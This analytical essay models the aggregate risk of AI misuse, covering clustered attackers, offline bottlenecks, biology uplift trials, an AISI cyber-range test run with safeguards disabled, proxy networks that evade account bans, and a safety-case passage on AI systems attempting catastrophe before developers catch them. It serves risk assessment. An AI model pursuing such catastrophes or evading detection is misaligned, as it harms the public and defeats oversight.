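Clustering multiplies the number of expected successes needed to reach a given probability by c. Unlike doubt about whether the harm is possible, it doesn't cap the probability. Expected successes also accumulate over time. With λ = 1 and c = 20, the chance of at least one success is 39% over ten years and 92% over fifty, if new actors keep appearing at the same rate.

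### How large is c?

Published cases suggest that c could be large for cyberattacks. Besides the hacker with more than 100 victims, Claims Journal mentions Russian-speaking extortionists who used an AI tool to break into seven organizations, and a separate series of break-ins at 25 companies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator who compromised nine Mexican government agencies in about two months. These four cases average about 35 victims each.

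That average is almost certainly too high as an estimate of c, because security companies and journalists write up large campaigns and seldom report an attacker with one victim. The correction for c also matters less than it seems, because cyberattackers are common. In about two weeks, Fagerland found roughly two dozen copies of the hacker's software in malicious use. Some may belong to the same people, but λ/c for break-ins of this kind is clearly far above one a year, so at least one break-in a year is certain with or without the correction. The value of c does affect how much the total varies from one period to the next, since a few busy people can account for much of it.

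For a mass-casualty attack, c is probably close to 1, because the attacker may die or be caught, and a large investigation would make a second attack by the same person much harder. Clustering therefore does little to lower the risk in Amodei's argument, where a single success could kill millions. It lowers the risk most for harms that one person can easily repeat, such as fraud and break-ins.

Another way to estimate c is to use the gaps between events, as Ye and Tang do. When events cluster, many gaps are very short and a few are long. This method needs a long record of events, and a harm that has never happened has no gaps to measure. Even with such a record, two unconnected attackers active in the same week would look like one cluster.

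### When no correction is due

If p is the chance that one actor succeeds at least once in the year, then n times p is already the expected number of successful actors. Dividing by c would count the clustering twice.

Suppose 100 million people use a system for 20 years, and one of them causes 20 incidents while the rest cause none. An analyst can calculate a rate from this record in two ways.

- Counting incidents gives 20 in two billion user-years, or one in 100 million per user per year. This makes λ one a year. The incidents came from one person, so c is 20, and the corrected probability is 4.9%.
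- Counting people who caused any incident gives one in two billion user-years. Multiplied by 100 million users, that is 0.05 successful people a year. The one-minus-product calculation gives 4.9% with no correction.

The two agree, as they should. But if the chance of one in 100 million was measured per person, dividing it by 20 would wrongly give 5% instead of 63%. The expected number of incidents should be adjusted upward instead, because an average of one successful person a year, with 20 incidents each, makes 20 incidents a year.

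The first thing to check about any estimate of p is its unit of counting. A company's tally of banned accounts gives a rate per account, and a police tally of victims gives a rate per incident. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online register of reported attacks, counts each operation once, so a campaign against 100 companies would add one to its total. That total rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in 2026 by mid-November. A rate based on operations needs little correction, except where the same actor runs several.

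### Repeated attempts by one actor

A hundred attempts by one person all depend on the same skill, motive and budget, so they are not a hundred separate chances. Someone who fails once for lack of skill will probably fail again for the same reason. Someone who loses interest, is arrested or runs out of money makes no more attempts. The hacker's agents worked through more than 1,200 sites using one set of instructions, fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, at a cost of about $4 per site. Bad instructions would have hurt every attempt, and running out of money would have ended all the remaining ones.

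Suppose 1,000 people want to cause some harm, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being able to. Those who are able succeed in one try out of ten, and the others never succeed. The average chance of success per try is then one in 10,000. If each person tries 100 times, there are 100,000 tries and ten expected successes. Treating the tries as independent gives a 99.995% chance of at least one success.

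The right figure for the chance of at least one success is 63%. On average, one person in the group is able, and an able person is almost sure to succeed at least once in 100 tries and succeeds about ten times on average. So c is 10 and λ/c is 1, which gives 63% under the clustering correction. Because more tries don't make anyone able, another 900 each would raise the expected number of successes to 100 but leave the chance of at least one at 63%.

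Repeated tries add much more risk at the start. If everybody tries once, the expected number of successes is 0.1, and the chance of at least one success is 9.5% whether or not the tries are independent. As long as even the most capable actor is unlikely to succeed, hardly anyone succeeds twice, so doubling the number of tries roughly doubles the risk. The calculation goes wrong once some people have made enough tries to succeed repeatedly while others still have no chance of succeeding.

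Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They used records of Pythia, a family of open language models, making repeated attempts at 128 problems from a standard test set. If a model solves a given problem with probability s per try, the chance that it has failed every time after k tries is (1 − s)^k. This falls exponentially, and the records confirmed it for each problem. (They tracked the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

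Averaged over all the problems, the failure rate fell much more slowly. It followed a power law, a constant times k^(−b), so each tenfold increase in tries divided it by the same factor. The decline was slower because a few problems are very hard. The easier ones soon add almost nothing to the average, and after many tries nearly all the remaining failures are on problems where s is tiny.

The gap can be large. If s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average of (1 − s)^k, the chance that all k tries fail, is 1/(k + 1). If every problem had the average s of one half, that chance would be 1/2^k.

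| Tries | Failure if every s is one half | Failure if s varies from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | less than one in 10^30 | 1% |

A single try cannot tell the two cases apart. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of problems near s = 0 behaves like s^(b−1). The more problems there are with a minute chance of success, the smaller b is and the less extra tries help. (The gamma-distributed case of shared doubt has the same slow decline.)

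If we apply this argument to attackers instead of problems, a risk calculation needs the average over attackers, because the number of attackers, n, times their average chance of success after k tries is the expected number who succeed. An analyst who measures the average success rate on one try and extrapolates to a thousand tries, as if every attacker had that rate, will overstate that number.

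The analogy is weak in one respect, because attackers can learn from a failed try and the model did not. When the hacker's agents found no weakness in one large company's public application, they searched for related systems and got in through one of those after hours of trial and error. If attackers learn enough from failures, later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and a rate measured on first tries would be too low. I expect this to matter most for cyberattacks, where a try takes little effort and the result comes back quickly.

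### When one account hides many people

Counting accounts can also miss people, because a company that builds an app on an AI model may send all its customers' requests through one account. Resellers also send customers' requests through their own accounts, but in secret. The laboratories in Anthropic's report bought access from commercial proxy services, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One such network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make the copying harder to detect.

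If 1,000 resold accounts serve 500 people each, 500,000 people appear in the records as 1,000 users. Multiplying the per-person chance of misuse by the number of accounts then gives an expected count 500 times too low for that group. A chance measured per account would give the correct total, but only if the measurements included resold accounts in the right proportion.

Resale can also make the clustering correction wrong. Suppose 20 successes come through one reseller's network. Investigators who see the same payment details and servers could reasonably conclude that one actor was responsible, set c to 20 and report a 5% chance instead of the 63% that independence gives. But if the successes came from 20 unrelated customers, c is 1 and 63% is correct. In a mixed network, one customer's requests may be spread over thousands of accounts while each account carries requests from many customers,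 so neither the number of accounts nor the number of networks gives the number of actors.

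## What happens when every attempt must pass the same offline bottleneck?

Someone who gets everything they want from an AI system may still have to do something it can't do for them, such as growing cells in a laboratory or turning a stolen password into cash. This step is an offline bottleneck. How it changes total risk depends on whether people pass it separately, all together, or only a few at a time.

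Suppose 100 million users each have an independent one-in-ten-million chance per year of reaching the offline step, so ten people a year reach it on average. Each bottleneck below cuts the expected number of successes from ten a year to about one.

- **A personal hurdle.** Everyone who reaches the step has their own 10% chance of getting through, perhaps because it takes a skill that one in ten of them has. This divides p by ten and leaves users independent. The one-minus-product calculation still works, and it gives 63%.
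- **A shared gate.** The step is open to everybody or to nobody. Perhaps all of them need the same material, which is on sale in one year out of ten. About ten people succeed in an open year and none in the others, so the at-least-one probability is 10%.
- **Limited capacity.** Only one person a year can get through, however many are waiting. At least one person arrives in 99.995% of years, so nearly every year has exactly one success.

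The three bottlenecks respond differently to changes in the number of people reaching them. The table gives the at-least-one probability, with the expected count in brackets.

| People reaching the step each year, on average | Personal hurdle | Shared gate | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% (0.1) | 6.3% (0.1) | 63% (0.63) |
| 10 | 63% (1) | 10% (1) | 99.995% (1) |
| 100 | 99.995% (10) | 10% (10) | nearly 100% (1) |

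When each user faces a separate hurdle, adding users pushes the probability of at least one success toward 100%. If they all must pass the same gate, that probability can't exceed the chance that the gate is open. Doubt about whether the harm is possible at all imposes a similar cap. Limited capacity at the bottleneck caps the number of successes but does almost nothing to prevent the first one. It also makes users compete, so the independence formula, one minus the product of the users' failure probabilities, can understate the risk. When the expected number of successes is one, the formula can give 63% when the true probability is nearly 100%, which is close to the largest possible understatement, a factor of 1.58.

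Safeguards in the AI system reduce the number of people who reach the offline step. Halving that number halves the expected successes if the step is a personal hurdle or a shared gate. If the step has limited capacity, reducing arrivals barely lowers the expected successes until arrivals fall close to that capacity.

### Moving stolen money

Bank fraud is a good example of limited capacity. Herley discusses it in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* as part of a wider argument that many technically possible attacks are unprofitable. Thieves can steal bank passwords cheaply and in bulk, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. So thieves recruit money mules, who accept a transfer from the victim's account and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Many mules don't know they are helping a thief. Each is useful once or twice before transactions start to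 bounce, and Herley concludes that recruiting mules is the bottleneck.

As an invented example, suppose thieves recruit 1,000 mules a year and each handles two transfers, which allows 2,000 thefts a year. If the thieves hold 100,000 stolen passwords, they can cash out 2% of them. If an AI tool brings them a million passwords, they can cash out only 0.2%, and there are still 2,000 thefts. A tool that persuaded twice as many people to act as mules would double the thefts with no extra passwords. Multiplying the number of users by each one's chance of stealing a password would miss both effects.

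Prices can help show which step is scarce. Herley cites anecdotal reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, as you would expect if passwords were plentiful but ways to cash them in were scarce.

I wouldn't treat the capacity as fixed, though. Thieves who get passwords for almost nothing can afford to pay mules more, which should attract more of them. Thieves can also look for a way around the step. Herley mentions ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, though he thinks it works best on people with poor backups. His sources date from 2012 and earlier, so mules may be more or less scarce now.

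The limit also applies only to theft of money. Herley points out that an attacker who wants a celebrity's password or a file of customer records has finished as soon as they get in.

### Laboratory skill

The need for laboratory skill is closer to a separate obstacle for each person, because one person's success at growing cells doesn't help a stranger grow them. AI can answer questions about laboratory work more easily than it can help a beginner do it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A trial that summer tested whether models of that generation could help beginners do laboratory work.

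In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

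Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

If the running example represents the risk without AI, and p changes in proportion to success on the core tasks, the 63% chance of at least one success a year falls to 21% at the bottom of the interval and rises to 93% at the top.

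Few participants finished, so the trial had little power to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

Other results lean toward a modest benefit:

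- In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group did, a difference just short of statistical significance.
- A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

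The pooled interval includes a doubling but not a tripling. Amodei gives both figures for Anthropic's own mid-2025 measurements, which may not cover the same tasks as the pooled ones.

In the trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. A real attacker would not have this help and would have to join the steps, which suggests a lower success rate. But an attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks and use newer, better models. The researchers warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

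#### What has changed since mid-2025?

No later randomized trial in a physical laboratory seems to have appeared. The closest thing to an update is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the trial's chat transcripts by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the think tank RAND. It reports that the mid-2025 models often gave participants wrong advice and that 2026 models advise more accurately. Poor manual skill was therefore not the only obstacle participants faced.

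This matters for independence as well as for p, because some of what looks like a personal hurdle may be shared. Beginners who fail because they lack practice fail separately, but if they fail because the model recommends the wrong materials, everyone who relies on it has the same problem, and a better model can remove it for all of them at once.

AI already helps beginners a great deal with digital work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The review concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

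*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so security professionals may be relying too heavily on inexperience to prevent it. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group taught themselves cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

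Widespread laboratory automation could make a user's own skill matter less and access to the machines matter more. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals, restock it and fix some breakdowns, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. If laboratories like this became common, their owners could refuse dangerous requests, which would act as a shared gate, or there could be too few machines to meet demand.

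Forecasters don't expect the total risk to rise as fast as novices' skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a hypothetical fivefold improvement from AI in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This would follow if about a quarter of the present risk scales with novices' skill, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. The rest could come from experts or accidents, or other bottlenecks could hold novices back. But forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in the trial, so I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate.

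### Motive and ability

Estimates of p can contain a second independence assumption. Analysts who have no direct measurement of p may multiply the share of people who want to cause a harm by the share who are able to, which is correct only if the two traits are unrelated.

In the earlier illustration, 10,000 of the 100 million users have the motive and 10,000 have the ability. Multiplying the two shares gives the p of the running example. For simplicity, we assume that anyone with both traits succeeds within the year.

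| How the traits are related | Correlation | Expected number with both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody with the motive has the ability | −0.0001 | 0 | 0% |
| Ability is 100 times rarer among people with the motive | −0.000099 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 1 | 63% |
| Ability is 100 times more common among people with the motive | 0.0099 | 100 | nearly 100% |
| Everyone with the motive has the ability | 1 | 10,000 | 100% |

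A correlation of −0.0001 between the two traits is enough to remove the risk completely, and no survey could detect a correlation that small. Even if researchers examined all 100 million people and found nobody with both traits, they would learn little, because that would happen 37% of the time if the traits were unrelated.

Amodei suspects that the correlation is negative, but his examples show that some people fall in the overlap. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded capture for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

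Suppose ability starts out 100 times rarer among people with the motive, as in the second row, and AI then gives it to another 10,000 of the 100 million users. This could break the link, as he fears, but the result depends heavily on which users gain the ability.

- If AI picks them without regard to motive, one of the 10,000 people with the motive gains the ability on average. The expected number with both traits goes from 0.01 to 1.01, and the chance of at least one success goes from 1% to 64%.
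- If AI helps only the kind of people who were already likely to become able, ability stays 100 times rarer among people with the motive. The expected number goes from 0.01 to 0.02, and the chance from 1% to 2%.

In both cases AI has doubled the number of able people, so a trial on ordinary volunteers would measure a doubling either way. Its results wouldn't show whether the danger had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

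So the main question is whether AI can supply the traits that dangerous people usually lack. It can supply knowledge, but it's much less clear whether it can supply months of patience. The laboratory trial can't settle this. Its participants were paid for their time and attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions on average, so as a group they were unusually persistent. Terrorists as patient as the September 11 hijackers, Amodei's example, would need AI only for the knowledge.

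Multiplying the pass rates of successive steps raises the same issue. If an attack has three steps and one person in ten can manage each, multiplying gives one in 1,000, but the true figure is one in ten if the same people can manage all three. Skills usually go together, so multiplying tends to make p too low. Correlated skills raise the true total relative to the estimate, while a negative link between motive and ability lowers it, so an estimate that ignores both could be too low or too high.

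Getting materials from suppliers is another step in a biological attack, but at present it is a weak barrier. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA filled an order containing a dangerous virus's genetic sequence. Screening that fails this often barely lowers p. If every supplier had to screen orders well, this step would become much harder for all attackers at once.

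### Attacks with few offline steps

An attack on a computer network may need no offline step. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the results of AISI's hardest simulated attack so far. The target was a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, working without human help, took control of the target systems in every run they completed.

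The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168.

In the laboratory trial, the 77 people with AI had about 12,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time between them, and four completed the core tasks, or about 3,000 hours per success. The physical work doesn't explain the whole gap between this trial and the network test, because the network test used models more than a year newer.

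The test conditions were unlike those an ordinary user would face. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show how the public versions perform. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits:

- Automated security software was running, but no human or AI team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
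- One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The models worked under some disadvantages, such as having no internet access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what they can do.

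Twelve successes in 12 independent runs would normally put the true success rate above 78%, with 95% confidence. But that is the rate for this network, which had the same setup error in every run. If every success depended on that error, the rate on a correctly configured network could be much lower. AISI plans to test starting points inside and outside the network separately, which should help settle this.

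We can learn more about how users are linked by comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have helped it, and GPT-6 Astra passed every completed run. When the skill is in the model, a new release can change the pass rate for everyone with access almost at once. The ability factor in p gets close to one, and p is then roughly the share of people who have both the motive and a way to use the model without its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want fuller access to its cyber abilities, so for now that share depends heavily on how well those measures work.

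An attacker may still face an offline step after the break-in, depending on the goal. Moving money out of the company's bank account requires a mule, but publishing its research or wiping its computers doesn't.

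## Does each further success add as much harm as the first?

Wiping one company's computers does about as much damage whether or not attackers have already hit another company, but stealing a customer file that another thief has already published adds much less harm than the first theft did. The one-minus-product calculation doesn't distinguish between these cases because it gives only the probability of at least one success.

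Let N be the number of successes in a year and h(N) the total harm they do, with h(0) = 0. Expected harm, the average of h(N) over all the ways the year could go, is the quantity that matters. Two common shortcuts are special cases of it.

- If the first success does damage D and later ones add nothing, expected harm is D times the at-least-one probability. Cooper's pathogen, which kills everyone, is the extreme example.
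- If every success does damage D, expected harm is D times the expected count λ. This holds however users are linked.

Many harms probably fall between the two.

### A worked example

Suppose the first success in a year costs 100 units and each further one costs 20. Three successes then cost 140. In any year with at least one success, h(N) = 100 + 20(N − 1), which is the same as 80 + 20N. In other words, every success costs 20, and a year with any successes costs an extra 80. So

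expected harm = 80 × (at-least-one probability) + 20 × λ.

Links between users affect only the first term. In the running example, where λ is one success a year, multiplying the expected count by the harm from a first success gives 100 units. If users are independent, the probability of at least one success is 63% and expected harm is about 71 units. If successes come in batches of 20 from the same actor, that probability drops to about 5% and expected harm to about 24. Expected harm stays between 20 and 100 units however users are linked, and it reaches 100 only if exactly one success happens every year.

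| Expected successes a year (λ) | 100 × λ | Independent users | Batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 71 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 280 | 231 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,080 | 2,079 |

When successes are rare, multiplication works well for independent users, since two successes seldom fall in the same year, but its estimate is four times too high for batches. When successes are common, batches hardly matter, because nearly every year has a success either way. The estimate is then almost five times too high in both columns, because multiplication counts every success as adding as much harm as the first.

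The length of the period also matters. The extra 80 units of harm might occur only once, as with the loss of a secret, rather than every year. Ten years of the running example with independent users would then produce 280 units of harm, as in the third row, rather than ten times 71.

An analyst can avoid this problem by using the average damage per success instead of the damage from a first success. Multiplying the expected count by the average damage gives the correct expected total if both come from the same conditions. But the average falls as the count rises. With independent users, it is 71 units when λ is 1 and 28 when λ is 10, so an average taken from years with few successes would overstate the damage in years with many.

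### When clustering raises expected harm

If the expected number of successes is fixed, clustering lowers expected harm when each further success adds less harm than the one before, leaves it unchanged when each adds the same amount, and raises it when each adds more.

To see why, suppose each independent success is replaced with a gamble that yields 20 successes with probability 1/20 and none otherwise. The average number of successes stays the same, but they now arrive in batches of 20 at a twentieth of the original rate, which is the clustered case. By Jensen's inequality, the gamble lowers expected harm if the harm curve flattens as N grows, because 20 successes at once then do less than 20 times the harm of one, and raises it if the curve steepens.

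Harm from attacks on hospitals could accelerate in this way. If one hospital goes offline, ambulances can drive to the next, but not if every hospital nearby is offline too. Suppose harm is 100 times the square of the number of successes, so that one success causes 100 units of harm and two cause 400. With λ at 1, expected harm is 200 units for independent users and 2,100 for batches of 20. But clustering lowers the probability of at least one success, so anyone who tracked only that probability would wrongly conclude that the hospitals were safer.

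Real harm curves may steepen and then flatten. Once every hospital in a region is offline, for example, one more attack there adds little harm. For such a curve, the effect of clustering depends on how many successes each cluster contains.

### Harm that would happen without AI

People committed fraud, broke into networks and planned attacks long before they had AI. If successes would average two a year without AI, and AI adds one more on average, the probability of at least one success in a year rises from 86% to 95%, assuming independence. AI adds about 9 percentage points, compared with 63 in the running example when there are no successes without AI. AI-assisted successes affect this measure only in the 14% of years that would otherwise have had none, and 14% of 63 is about 9.

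In the worked example, AI would add about 27 units of expected harm to this baseline, compared with 71 if there were no other attacks. This reduction is smaller than the reduction in probability because each further success still adds 20 units of harm.

The probability of at least one break-in a year is useless as a measure of added harm, because at least one is certain anyway and a thousand more wouldn't change the probability. For a biological attack that kills millions, the baseline probability is probably close to zero, so subtracting it makes almost no difference. If such attacks averaged one a century without AI, adding an average of one a year would still raise the probability of at least one in a given year by nearly 63 percentage points.

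AI-assisted successes can also replace ones that the same people would have achieved without AI. If half of them do, the total in the example rises from 2 to 2.5 and the probability rises to 92%. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a catastrophe as caused by AI only if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems. A count of all attacks in which somebody used a chatbot could include attacks that don't meet this definition.

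### How defenders' reactions change later chances

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues explain how developers could write one for advanced AI. They reject the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n as "naive", partly because developers may see an attempt fail and react, which lowers the chance that later attempts succeed. They mainly discuss AI systems that try to cause a catastrophe on their own, but they add that the same applies to close calls in misuse.

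As a deliberately extreme example, they imagine a developer who withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one competent attempt, and restores them only after a new review. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches any. If attempts are independent and continue until one of these things happens, the probability of a catastrophe is

P(succeeds) / (P(caught) + P(succeeds)),

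where both probabilities are per attempt. Attempts that neither succeed nor get caught drop out, because they only postpone the outcome.

Suppose each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding and a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The usual formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Under the extreme policy, the chance is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and it stays there no matter how many more attempts would have followed.

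The paper names two ways this can go wrong.

- Attackers can learn from attempts that nobody catches. If practice raised the chance of success to one in 100 per attempt, the answer would go from 1% to 9%. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving AI systems a generous number of practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.
- Many attempts can start at once, before anybody has time to react. If 100 begin together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%, and if all 1,000 do, it is 63% again.

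Such a drastic policy is hard to imagine for misuse, because a developer that catches one customer planning an attack will ban that customer, not cut off the other 100 million. If 1,000 different people each make one attempt, bans alone leave the chance of at least one success at 63%. To lower it, the developer has to make a change that affects people it hasn't caught, such as adding a new filter. Suppose each catch leads to a fix that halves the success rate of all later attempts. Each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so on average it multiplies the later success rate by 0.95. The expected number of successes is then at most 0.001 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.02, compared with one if there are no fixes. This assumes attackers have no other model to turn to.

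Reactions to failed attempts lower λ, whereas clustering only changes how the successes are grouped. Reactions to successes reduce risk less. If defenders always prevent further successes after the first one in a year, and users are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success is still 63%. The expected count falls from 1 to 0.63, and expected harm in the worked example falls from 71 units to 63. An estimate of p from a period when defenders were already reacting includes these effects, so subtracting them would count them twice.

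Attackers react too, sometimes to the defense itself. When a software maker publishes a flaw and its fix, it also tells attackers where to look. In *Google*, an article for the news site The Record, Greig (2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's software. Google's researchers saw a group of attackers exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups followed within a week. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and work out what a fix changed.

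Users can also take years to install a fix. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a newsletter from Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that about a third of the flaws attackers are known to use date from 2025 or earlier. A developer that runs its own AI model can change it for every user at once, so its responses should take effect faster than fixes that millions of people have to install. The developer loses that advantage when people download a model and run it themselves.

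### Does repeated persuasion add up?

If one conversation with a chatbot can shift a person's political opinion, many conversations might shift it much further. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, put long exposure to the test. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

1. a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
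2. an ordinary chatbot
3. an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation that openly tried to persuade

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

This is weak evidence of diminishing returns because the experiment compared two kinds of persuasion, not earlier and later exposures to the same kind. The covert arguments may have been weak from the start, or the topic may have come up too seldom for them to matter. The researchers stress that chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. To measure diminishing returns, an experiment would have to give people different numbers of the same conversation.

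The result is better evidence against multiplying a laboratory effect by a number of users. For 100 million people, a shift of 21 points would mean 21 million changed answers, and a shift of 1 point would mean one million. Weak persuasion by the AI probably doesn't explain the result. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments covering 18,978 conversations, in which AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. But covert persuasion would be hard to notice, so this lack of evidence is weaker evidence than the experiment.

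If a million people switch sides in an election, the margin changes by two million votes, which can decide a close race but makes no difference to a landslide. The harm is close to zero until the result flips, jumps at that point, and then grows little. Neither the at-least-one probability nor simple multiplication fits this pattern.

### Software flaws in 2026

Software flaws offer a larger natural experiment, because AI has suddenly made them much easier to find. Researchers give each publicly known flaw a number in a shared catalog called CVE. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching.

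VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%. If attackers could use only a fixed number of flaws, that share should have halved. At 1.4%, the two totals imply roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026 so far and 670 in 2025. On these figures, an additional flaw was about as likely to be exploited as an earlier one, which is consistent with exploitation growing in proportion to the number of flaws.

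Other counts show slower growth. Rosendahl found that the number of published flaws (CVEs) rose by 105% in a year, while the US government's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities grew by only 37%. So the additional flaws came with about a third as many exploited ones per flaw as the earlier ones had. Even a third may be too high, because the catalog had grown by 30% the year before without a comparable surge in published flaws.

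Google's count is in between. Greig reports that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 for all of 2025. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 67% higher than in 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts Google's figure for the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, which would be nearly proportional to the growth in disclosures.

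Flaws that AI finds may be somewhat less useful to attackers than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 1% of them had led to attacks by July. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) notes that attackers had used only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September announcements, though that number will probably rise because they had had only a few weeks to work on them. Dontje also expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. If so, this year's growth rate is a poor guide to the next decade's.

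The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so part of the growth in published flaws comes from better record-keeping. If so, the real number of known flaws has less than doubled, and the 37% rise in exploited flaws is closer to proportional to that growth than it looks. The catalogs also use different counting rules. For the eight months in which Google counted 141 exploited flaws, Zero Day Clock lists 674, partly because it includes older flaws that a catalog listed for the first time.

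It is therefore plausible that exploited flaws grow roughly in proportion to known flaws, but also that they grow at about a third of that rate. But h(N) measures harm, which varies from one exploited flaw to the next. An attacker needs only one way into a company, so a second exploitable flaw in the same network adds little harm. A single flaw in widely used software, however, can expose thousands of companies. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to consider how exposed their own systems are and what a break-in would cost the business. Estimating total harm requires the same information, which none of these counts include.

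## When does assuming independence make the danger look too small?

Assuming independence understates the danger when the harm depends on how many misuse attempts succeed close together. Links between users can make a year with no successes more likely and a year with ten successes hundreds of thousands of times more likely, even if the average number per year stays the same.

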